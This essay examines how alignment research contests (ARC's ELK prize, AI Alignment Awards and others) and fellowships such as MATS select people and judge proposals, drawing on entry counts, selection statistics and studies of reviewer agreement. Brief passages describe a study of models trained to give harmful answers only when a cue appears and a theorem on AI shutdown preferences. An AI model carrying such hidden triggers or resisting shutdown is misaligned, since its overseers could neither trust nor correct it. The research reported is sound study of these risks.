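The families in ARC's summary, including those that didn't win, covered about 90% of the entries. Most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, but several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to its researchers. The researchers were surprised by the number and quality of entries, and admitted they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

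ARC credited 29 entries by name in the prize-winning families, and 16 of them were in the second-AI family. One of the 16 was Karnofsky's, which couldn't win money. If the other 15 each received at least the minimum prize, ARC paid at least $75,000 for versions of one idea. That was poor value as a way to get new ideas, but a reasonable way to find people who could do this kind of research. Someone who arrives at a researcher's idea within weeks has shown some ability, even if the idea is of little use to the researcher.

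However, the entrants weren't working independently. They had all read the same long report, which taught them the game through examples. On the contest page, ARC told them that better data alone probably wouldn't work and advised them to look inside the model for something to reward or penalise. Similar ideas from 16 people who followed this advice are weaker evidence that the approach is promising than similar ideas from 16 people who had read different things. The problem might also have only a few natural answers. ARC could have tested this by giving some entrants only the vault story and seeing whether their proposals fell into the same families.

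An experiment in another field shows that sharing work during a contest can lead people to try fewer approaches. In *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), Boudreau and Lakhani divided 733 people into matched groups to work on a computational biology problem. Some groups could see other people's solutions during the contest, and the rest saw them only at the end. The published version, *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015), reports that people who saw solutions early tried fewer approaches, and that their performance rose smoothly and clustered near the best level achieved. When solutions stayed hidden until the end, more people entered, and they worked harder and tried more approaches, but much of their effort went into weaker ones.

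Unlike the biology contest, ELK had no scores that could show which approaches were weaker, so a narrower search could more easily have missed a good one. ARC also published counterexamples, which may steer people less than a running display of full entries.

The Alignment Research Center said that its judging standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes but had no time to correct them. It also warned that not winning wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value, because many interesting entries had failed one of the listed counterexamples. An unsuccessful entrant would have learned more from knowing which counterexample their proposal failed than from the result alone.

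### What became of the ideas

None of the winning families became a solution, and they are hard to trace in ARC's later work. Later in 2022 ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on an open problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. The paper is about how to estimate the result of a calculation by treating its parts as unrelated until there is a reason not to. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and each input is 1 half the time. The first estimate is that it outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If someone notices that both inputs come from the same wire, the estimate rises to a half. ARC hoped to use such reasoning to explain a predictor's output and notice when the usual explanation no longer applied, which is quite different from adding a penalty to the reporter's training.

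ARC's influence on entrants is easier to see. In a 2023 contest, Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa won $6,000 for proposing a way to simplify an AI's workings in stages until people could check them, and compared the method's "approximate proofs" to what ARC had been trying to do.

ELK seems to have been still unsolved in 2026, when Chen and colleagues gave it as an example of a problem that is hard to supervise.

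### A prize that lost its entrants

The AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano funded, began in November 2017 without a set problem. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *Announcement* that the first round received over 40 entries, far more than they had expected, and that they had raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. According to LessWrong, the next three rounds received 37, 12 and 10 entries. LessWrong gives the total paid as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the rounds add up to $60,000.

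In a later *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling. In the discussion, one person suggested that about 30 people had tried early on and been discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write. Another had stopped considering the prize because the winners seemed to be mostly established people who would have done the work anyway.

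Others disagreed. One researcher said that without the prize they would probably have written the essay on their research agenda much later or not at all. A student who had won an earlier round came up with the core of the idea within the first hour, then developed it alongside coursework for 5 to 10 hours a week over a few months. Another commenter argued that a prize might need more than a year to change what people worked on, because people had to believe the prize would still exist when they finished.

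One of the organisers concluded that a prize for the best work wasn't the best way to bring people into the field, because beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes competition. Another commenter had proposed two separate prizes, one for prestige and one that paid any entry that reached a certain standard, minus any funding the work had already received. Like the second prize, ARC's rule paid any entry that met a standard, so a newcomer could win without beating a professional, but ARC didn't subtract other funding.

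### An open contest for newcomers

AI Alignment Awards set two questions in 2022: how to stop an AI from learning the wrong goal in training, and how to ensure that a powerful AI lets people shut it down. The contest was mainly for newcomers. Entries could be up to 500 words, plus supporting material. They could propose a solution, define the problem better, identify a new difficulty or make progress in some other way. The advertised maximum prize was $100,000.

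The contest received 118 entries. AI Alignment Awards gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000. It also reported five honourable mentions of $1,000, though it listed six. The winning entries included theorems, a theory of how human values arise, and a finished paper on using language models to write tests for language models. The contest paid only three of that paper's four authors because the fourth had advised the organisers.

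Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two seemingly sensible requirements for an AI with an off switch conflict. The first is that, between two actions with the same chance of shutdown, the AI prefers the one with the higher expected value. The second is that it prefers an action that does better both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, regardless of how the action affects the chance of shutdown. The conflict appears with four actions (the numbers are invented).

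| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The AI must prefer A to B because A does better in both cases. It must prefer B to C because they carry the same risk and B has the higher expected value. For the same two reasons, it must prefer C to D and D to A, so its preferences are circular. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful for analysing other proposals, since each would have to give up one of the requirements.

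Thane Ruthenis, whom ARC had also credited in the ELK contest, won $11,000 for a proposal on how an AI might learn goals related to the intended one. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising" but showed an unusually strong understanding of one part of the problem. That is a sensible reason to reward a person, but an entrant who saw only the prize amounts might think the judges had endorsed the plan.

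The choice of judges drew criticism before the contest ended. One machine-learning researcher said the four judges had only one first-author paper at a leading conference between them, and guessed that more than 60% of people in their lab would see the panel as a bad sign about alignment research. The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought about the contest's two problems. A corrigibility researcher objected that two of the judges believed alignment needed a scientific revolution and might undervalue less radical proposals. Choosing judges with more varied views would have addressed both criticisms better than choosing judges with more citations.

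### A weekend hackathon

Entrants in a hackathon submit a small piece of finished work instead of a proposal. Apart Research, which organises such events, held one on testing AI in December 2022, online and at five sites. Of the 63 people who signed up, 34 submitted a total of 11 projects. The two judges ranked the projects separately, found that they agreed on the top four and an honourable mention, and awarded $2,200.

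One winning team took an existing method for finding, without human labels, what a language model knows, and tested it on moral questions, some clear and some ambiguous. The results fell into two groups on the clear questions but spread out on the ambiguous ones. This small experiment was related to ELK but far from ELK's worst case.

The honourable mention went to a benchmark that measured how well models resist training on wrong examples. A reader pointed out that a model that always answered "42" would get a perfect score, because no training could change its answer. Two judges had missed this flaw, even though it could be explained in one comment and they had a concrete project to evaluate. The reader suggested comparing how much a model learns from good and bad examples.

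In an exit survey at the end of the weekend, the share of participants who said they were interested in working on AI safety had risen by ten percentage points. But none of the organisers in this section seems to have published a systematic count of what entrants did later. Individual cases, such as Ruthenis's second prize or the friend mentioned earlier who joined Anthropic after working on ELK, can't show how many careers a contest changed.

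| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | about 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $610 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | $1,390 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | about $66,000 | $560 |
| Apart Research hackathon | 11 | 4 | $2,200 | $200 |

A low cost per entry doesn't make a contest good value, since an entry may be anything from a few hundred words to months of research. Better comparisons would require knowing what people would have done without the prize. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a scholarly review, calls this the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes and finds "a very small evidence base" on it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found relatively little published work on large prizes with criteria set in advance.

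### A narrow question or an open one

A Rethink Priorities researcher also spent about 16 hours studying whether someone should offer an alignment prize of tens of millions of dollars or more. The researcher favoured questions with a clear winning condition, so that entrants would know more than that some alignment researchers must like their proposal, and noted that successful prizes had often been for engineering problems. The researcher saw the lack of a suitable question as the main obstacle. By the study's rough middle estimate, a billion-dollar prize might buy 175,000 hours of research at about $5,700 an hour, which is 100 times the rate suggested above for ELK.

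A narrow question makes entries easier to compare, and a single counterexample can apply to many of them. But a narrow question also commits entrants to the organiser's view of what matters. If ARC was wrong about the importance of ELK, nearly 200 entries addressed the wrong problem. An open question lets someone like Snyder contribute a result that the organisers didn't ask for, but the judges must then compare a theorem with a set of tests. That difficulty is acceptable if the organiser mainly wants to find talented people, but probably not if they need an answer to a particular problem.

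### Publishing counterexamples

A published list of counterexamples lets entrants reject their own weak ideas and lets judges give reasons for rejection that entrants can check. It may also lead everyone to look for small changes that avoid the listed counterexamples. An organiser could avoid some of this by running two rounds. Entrants would see only the problem in the first round, and then the organiser would publish the common ideas with their counterexamples and invite a second attempt. The first round would also show how much of the repetition among proposals comes from the problem itself rather than the list.

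Organisers could now prepare for a contest with less effort by asking several LLMs to solve the problem, then publishing counterexamples to the ideas that recur before opening the contest. Entrants who planned to submit a chatbot's first answer would have to improve on it, though this could also steer people towards the models' framing of the problem.

### Paying for ideas or for critiques

An organiser can pay people to find faults instead. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, invited essays that might change its views on AI risk and on when advanced AI would arrive. Its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) reports that it paid $225,000 in total. One of the two first prizes of $50,000 went to Quintin Pope, who argued that evolution gives no evidence for the sudden jump in abilities that Soares expects.

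An organiser later said that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", although Open Philanthropy had chosen them as the best challenges to those views. The essays may have been unconvincing or the judges hard to convince. A funder could learn more by asking judges to record their probabilities before and after reading each entry.

Critiques of a specific proposal are easier to judge, because a counterexample either defeats the proposal or doesn't. ARC rewarded new counterexamples that entrants submitted with their own proposals, but most entries stayed private during the contest, so entrants had little chance to critique each other's work. An organiser could publish the leading entries halfway through and pay the first person to find a counterexample to each. A single good counterexample would have defeated 16 credited entries in the second-AI family.

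## How fellowships choose people and projects, and how far judges agree

Fellowship organizers have to predict how well applicants will do research over the next few months, whereas contest judges read a finished proposal. MATS accepts about 4% to 7% of applicants. For summer 2026 it planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

### From application to offer

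People could apply for that cohort until 18 January 2026, and MATS expected the general application to take an hour or two. Applicants described their experience and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. An LLM then screened out anyone who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

In the second stage, an LLM graded the remaining applications against written criteria. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is MATS's name for the summer 2026 cohort) gives the formula that combined the grades on the empirical track:

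score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine learning made up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was distant. A physicist with the top grade of 4 for research and 3 for everything else would score 2.7, while an alignment researcher with the same grades would score 3.5.

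In the third stage, applicants chose which streams to apply to, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors could set tests and hold interviews before ranking the applicants they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
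| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36% |
| A stream tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 24% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. Mentors turned down 615 applicants, but 1,399 had already been eliminated before the mentors' review, most of them because of the second-stage grades. An LLM assigned those grades using a list of criteria, and they accounted for most rejections overall.

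### What the scores predicted

MATS (2026) examined its selection process in 31 short analyses of internal data from five cohorts. The analyses are dated 10 May 2026 and name no author. One technical note refers to a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did some of the work. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are more reliable.

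MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compared empirical applicants whom a mentor ranked with those whom no mentor ranked. In random pairs with one applicant from each group, the ranked applicant had the higher central score about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure includes applicants whom the score had already eliminated and whom mentors therefore couldn't rank. Among applicants who reached the mentors, it was 68%.

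MATS also let some low scorers through, and mentors' rankings of them give a rough idea of how many good applicants the central score missed. Mentors ranked 11% of the 118 people added despite low scores, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. They also ranked five of the 14 people who got through because of a high coding-test result, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through normally. Mentors would presumably have ranked a smaller share of the low scorers whom MATS didn't add.

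Mentors' rankings are also only predictions. For earlier cohorts, MATS could compare applications with mentors' evaluations of fellows during the programme. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines CodeSignal, a standard coding test. The table's middle column again shows how often an admitted applicant had outscored one who wasn't admitted. The last column shows a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

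| Cohort | Admitted applicant scored higher | Correlation with mentors' evaluations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 78% | 0.02 |

The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight, because it predicts who gets in but not who does well. That goes too far, because MATS has evaluations only for people it admitted. Suppose a programme admits anyone whose coding and research marks, each out of ten, add up to at least 12. An applicant with 4 for coding needs at least 8 for research, but one with 9 for coding needs only 3. Among those admitted, the weaker coders will tend to be the better researchers, so mentors may rate weak and strong coders alike even if coding skill helps everyone. All three cohorts have this problem, so finding the same result in each doesn't remove it. The test may still help identify applicants who can't write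 an experiment, even if it is useless for choosing among strong ones.

Adding education, experience and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' grades to the coding test didn't predict mentors' evaluations much better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all these factors together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in evaluations in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested each formula on the same fellows it had used to fit it.

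Mentors grade fellows separately on skill in their field, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four grades. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments apparently also tends to grade the fellow highly for commitment.

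MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a more concrete outcome, whether fellows later published. When a fellow who published was compared with one who didn't, its formulas gave the first a higher predicted chance of publishing 72% to 78% of the time. Earlier publications were the most useful predictor in the two latest cohorts. The samples were again small, and the latest fellows had had only about six months to publish.

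Medical schools have had similar difficulty. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, used data on thousands of graduates of programmes that train doctors to do research. It found that measures such as college grades and admission-test scores predicted neither how students did in the programme nor how much research they did later. The data exclude rejected applicants.

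### References and second attempts

Among types of reference, one from someone at an AI safety organisation was most strongly associated with mentors ranking an applicant. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows with such a reference averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' evaluations, against 7.31 for the others. Once MATS controlled for its reviewers' grades, the reference did not help predict those evaluations. The analysis still recommends pointing these references out to mentors, but doing so would help applicants who already know someone in the field and do little to identify better researchers.

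About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. It attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages of selection, but among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the rates were still 25.9% and 14.6%. An earlier rejection therefore doesn't rule out later success, and MATS encourages people to reapply. But the figures don't show that reapplying improves anyone's chances, since applicants who came close the first time may be more likely to try again.

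Newcomers without the usual background also get in. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who had no machine-learning experience on their résumé when they applied for autumn 2026, and who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team.

For autumn, MATS added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, and moved to three fellowships a year. The analysis had also recommended a minimum central score, a shorter test of research taste and a clearer policy on applicants' use of AI. By the winter 2027 round, which closed to applicants in September 2026, MATS was giving empirical applicants its standard tests before the mentors' review. It still used a coding assessment, which took three to five hours.

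### A test of research taste

In the summer round, each stream decided whether to use the research-taste test, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results by grade for the 393 people who took it.

| Grade | Applicants | Mean score | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
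| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64 | 12% |

The test predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the central score did for the same people (63% and 62%). The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the test measures something the application doesn't. But mentors seem to have seen the test results, since high scores did little to help people flagged for misusing AI. Some of the test's apparent predictive power may therefore come from mentors acting on the scores.

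Agreeing with mentors is also not the same as having taste, and MATS had no evaluations of the summer fellows when it analysed the test. The flagged applicants' average matched that of the top grade, which suggests that an LLM could already produce excellent answers in early 2026.

Another part of the application may reward agreement more directly. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes scoring applicants from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. The overview calls this a cheap and effective screen but advises against trusting it blindly. Applicants who have thought carefully about the risks and disagree with the reference lose marks, as do those who have never thought about them.

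### Whose project it is

Some MATS streams ask applicants for a research proposal, but the project usually has to fit the mentor's agenda. MATS also selects the mentors. For winter 2024-25, it asked advisers to rate prospective mentors out of ten and used 5 and 7 as cut-offs. If the advisers don't rate any prospective mentor in a newcomer's subject highly, there may be no stream for the newcomer to apply to.

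In Anthropic's Fellows Program, full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute write project proposals and pitch them to the fellows (Baig, Joren and Benton, *TASTE*, 2026). Each project is meant to take one or two people four months. The proposals first compete with one another, and 74 were under consideration at one stage for the January 2026 cohort. Mentors also propose the projects in SPAR, a part-time remote programme, and newcomers apply to the ones they want to join.

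Fellowships mostly select newcomers for their promise and leave the choice of problem to established researchers. This spares newcomers from spending their fellowship on an idea that others have already tried, but nobody may ever assess the idea they arrived with. A lot therefore depends on how well the established researchers judge proposals.

### Whether experts agree

MATS's records suggest that judges often look for different things. Its *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* finds that interpretability mentors strongly favoured applicants with high grades in mathematics and research. Mentors working on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

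MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking with the central score. The correlations averaged about 0.15 and ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. This range is weak evidence about any particular mentor, because most streams ranked fewer than a dozen people, and random rankings of six people would often give a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4.

Reviewers also grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' evaluations (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts) and hardly at all with later publication. This isn't a clean test of agreement, because the reviewers judged a plan while the mentors judged several months of work.

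Baig and colleagues ran a cleaner study. They began with 93 of the proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering reduced these to three per question, 135 in all. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the researchers' own. Baig and colleagues thought this made the proposals better but less novel.

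Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then judged the proposals as if they were choosing projects for fellows. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, scored each from 1 (a typical LLM idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and said how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

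Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. They compared across pairs because people who had just talked to each other might have agreed only through persuasion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
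| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, but it seemed to make strong confidence more meaningful. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't have that effect.

Agreement can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability p. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

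agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53% would mean that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and 68% would mean 80%. These estimates are optimistic, because judges who share a mistaken view also agree. Nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show which proposals were better.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an LLM classify 129 disagreements. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could settle many of these. But 23% arose because judges had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% because they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A proposal that fails for either of the last two reasons might have succeeded with another equally competent judge.

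### What the benchmark leaves out

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals with a fairly reliable answer about which was better. They kept a pair only if one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both judgements after discussion. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, mostly of proposals written for different questions. The other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

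That figure applies to the easy cases. Among proposals for the same question, only 19 of 353 comparisons met the requirements for confidence and score gap. Suppose a panel has 20 proposals and money for five. Everyone agrees that three are excellent and 12 are hopeless, so the panel only has to choose two of the remaining five. A benchmark built from confident judgements with wide score gaps would mostly compare the excellent proposals with the hopeless ones, so a judge could do well on it and still be no help in choosing those two.

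Even after filtering, the other researchers mostly disagreed with the chosen answer on 16 of the 92 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers, so a model might do better by learning that person's preferences than by having good general judgement.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% with more time to reason.

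The models often favoured the proposal that answered the original question more directly, despite instructions to judge the research itself. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Some models also changed their estimates considerably when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

These results are hard to reconcile with the high marks of MATS applicants who misused AI on the taste test. One possible explanation is that a written taste test rewards persuasive assessments of a research direction, and writing those may take different skills from predicting which proposal an expert will prefer.

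Real judges can also fail to recognize LLM-written proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two such proposals, picked from 40, in the selection of projects for Anthropic's fellows without telling the judges. Nobody noticed that an LLM had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. In a separate comparison, researchers preferred human-written proposals to a model's about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split is weak evidence that the proposals were equally good.

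### Predicting what researchers did next

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* uses the experiments in a published paper, rather than experts' opinions, as an example of good judgement. It hides everything but the main finding and asks models to propose what the researchers did next. Each model could make up to 64 proposals per attempt, and another LLM then decided whether any of them matched a hidden experiment.

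| Paper | Hidden findings | Found by at least one model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 11 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2 |

Conditional Misalignment is about models that behave well until a cue appears. In one experiment, researchers trained models on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish, and the models gave harmful answers only when a question mentioned something like the sea. The models in the test suggested changing the proportion of poisonous recipes and trying further safety training, both of which the researchers had done. They never suggested the other five experiments, which concerned inoculation prompting. In that technique, developers tell a model to behave badly while training it on bad examples, hoping it will behave well without the instruction.

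The models proposed other reasonable experiments, such as asking someone who hadn't seen the training data to find the cue, but these counted as failures because the paper didn't include them. The method therefore measures how well a model predicts particular researchers' choices, and a model with better ideas could score badly. A commenter also found a mistake in the check for whether models had memorised the papers, and worried about the small number of papers and attempts. The reply accepted that the check was flawed, though both sides doubted that memorisation explained the results.

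### Grant reviewers and novelty

Agreement is low in other fields too. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the NIH, the main American funder of medical research. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and compared the scores and written comments. Reviewers of the same application agreed no more than they would by chance. They also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score.

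All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. They would probably have agreed more if some proposals had been very weak. Fellowships and funders face a similar situation once they have removed the weakest applicants, which is when judges' preferences affect the outcome most.

Judges can also share a bias, and adding more judges doesn't correct it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals among 142 reviewers, who each evaluated 15. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, the second result can't come from experts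 receiving worse proposals.

The experiment gives newcomers with unusual ideas some reason to expect low scores, especially from specialists. The reviewers may have been right, though, since highly novel projects may fail more often.

Baig and colleagues, by contrast, found that researchers tended to prefer the proposals that LLMs rated as more novel, with correlations of about 0.4, and to dislike those that LLMs rated as easier to carry out. This may be because a typical LLM proposal is too conventional, so a little novelty stands out. The filter that favoured proposals resembling existing ones had also removed some of the most unusual proposals before any researcher saw them. Testing whether alignment researchers penalise highly novel work would require putting those proposals back and then funding a few that the judges disagreed about.

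## How mentors teach judgement, and whether it works

When Baig and colleagues asked experienced researchers to compare proposals, the researchers agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. So although a few months with a mentor should make fellows better at choosing research, a fellow who learns to share one mentor's preferences may not have learned much that other researchers would call good judgement.

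### What there is to learn

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that "research taste" covers every project decision that has no obvious right answer. A researcher has to decide, for example, whether an odd result deserves another week's work, or which of a dozen findings the paper should be about. Many people use the term more narrowly, to mean a talent for picking problems.

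Small improvements in taste matter because a project contains many decisions that depend on it. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher gets five of them right. Someone who is right 60% of the time will succeed about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and someone who is right 80% of the time will succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Nanda divides taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time. A conceptual framework is the technical knowledge that lets a researcher explain that feeling or overrule it. The other two parts are knowing what the field has tried and still needs, and having enough conviction to keep going after setbacks. Nanda finds that people usually acquire conviction well before they develop good intuitions. He has mentored people who were too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing some of those ideas fail tended to help them.

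Reading can supply much of the framework, but intuition requires many examples with known outcomes. Nanda compares it to a neural network that starts with poor guesses and improves with data. Beginners can get more from each example by writing down what they expect and why, and later checking whether they were right because of luck, execution or judgement. They can do the same with a published paper by reading the method and guessing the results. However, published papers mostly describe ideas that worked, so readers see too few failures.

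Choosing problems gives the slowest feedback of all, which is why Nanda has beginners start with quicker decisions, as mentioned earlier.

### Predicting a mentor's verdict

A big experiment may take a month, or about 720 hours, to show whether an idea was good. A mentor's opinion is less reliable than an experimental result, but a mentor can discuss ten ideas in an hour, which is roughly 7,000 times faster per idea.

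In the first exercise in Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a newcomer lists some research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ones they still disagree about after reflection. Nanda adds a step in which the newcomer predicts the mentor's answer and reasoning before hearing them. When the prediction is wrong, the newcomer tries to find out what the mentor knew or noticed. They repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they have missed, which Nanda calls one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

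It would help to record the newcomer's own opinion separately from the prediction, as in this invented example.

| Idea | Own score | Predicted score | Mentor's score | Result when someone tried it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Measure how much models flatter users | 7 | 5 | 5 | Useful |
| Train a checker on planted software faults | 6 | 7 | 3 | Useful |
| Give an AI a written moral code | 8 | 3 | 2 | Failed |
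| Repeat a known experiment on a newer model | 3 | 6 | 7 | Taught nobody anything |

The predictions are off by an average of 1.5 points, so this newcomer already knows the mentor fairly well. The newcomer's own scores differ from the mentor's by an average of 3.75 points. If this gap shrinks during the fellowship, the newcomer has come to agree more with the mentor, but only the last column can show whether that is an improvement. The mentor was wrong about the second and fourth ideas, so adopting the mentor's scores would have made the newcomer worse at judging both.

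The last column may stay empty for years, because a newcomer can try very few of their own ideas. Olah suggests watching for other people who try them. Someone who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue, so other people's results give them feedback on the rest. Seeing their own idea in somebody else's paper can be painful, though.

Some of Olah's other exercises counter a mentor's influence. Newcomers look for ways their own research community has been wrong over the past few years, and try to state the strongest version of a rival group's view. Olah also warns that some PhD students bend their interests to please an adviser and end up with ideas that are mainly compromises. He would rather they switch groups, or adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to show good taste within them.

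Olah called his post a rough note and said he was "hardly an expert". He thought exercises like these had improved his own taste and helped the occasional person he mentored or managed.

Two researchers who responded to him had a lower opinion of mentors. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, while most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, and admitted that this advice could be used against itself.

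Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias. Suppose 100 students ignore their mentors and ten do important work, while another 100 follow their mentors and 30 of them do. The ten successful students in the first group can truthfully say that they ignored advice and succeeded, even though ignoring it cut a student's chances by two thirds.

### Shoulder advisors

A shoulder advisor is a mental copy of another person, detailed enough to predict what they would say. *Shoulder Advisors 101*, written by a former instructor in rationality workshops, reports that a surprising number of people said basic advice on the subject was useful to them and stayed useful over time.

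In *MATS Models*, Wentworth described the 2022 MATS programme as a chance to test his best guesses about how to produce strong researchers. One test was an exercise called "train a shoulder John". He usually gave sparse feedback, but for two days he gave participants a great deal so that they could learn to predict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky did the same on a third day.

Someone with a shoulder advisor can consult it without taking up the real person's time, and can also use it to help others. For example, someone playing "shoulder John" helped Nicholas Kross see that their research ideas were really topics.

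In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, one participant called the course a very good experience overall and reported picking up some of the skills that Wentworth considers useful. The participant guessed that other alignment researchers would put less emphasis on some of these skills.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's exercise could do harm unless people kept the imagined advisor separate from their own thinking. He had the impression that too many people had already trained a "shoulder Eliezer", an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky, which led them to think about alignment using a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. He thought this had probably made alignment research worse on average.

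Wentworth replied that he had chosen the exercise to keep his views separate from the participants' own. He had since disagreed with one participant several times, and the participant had told him that they had predicted this using their "John model". The participant could evidently predict Wentworth's opinion without sharing it.

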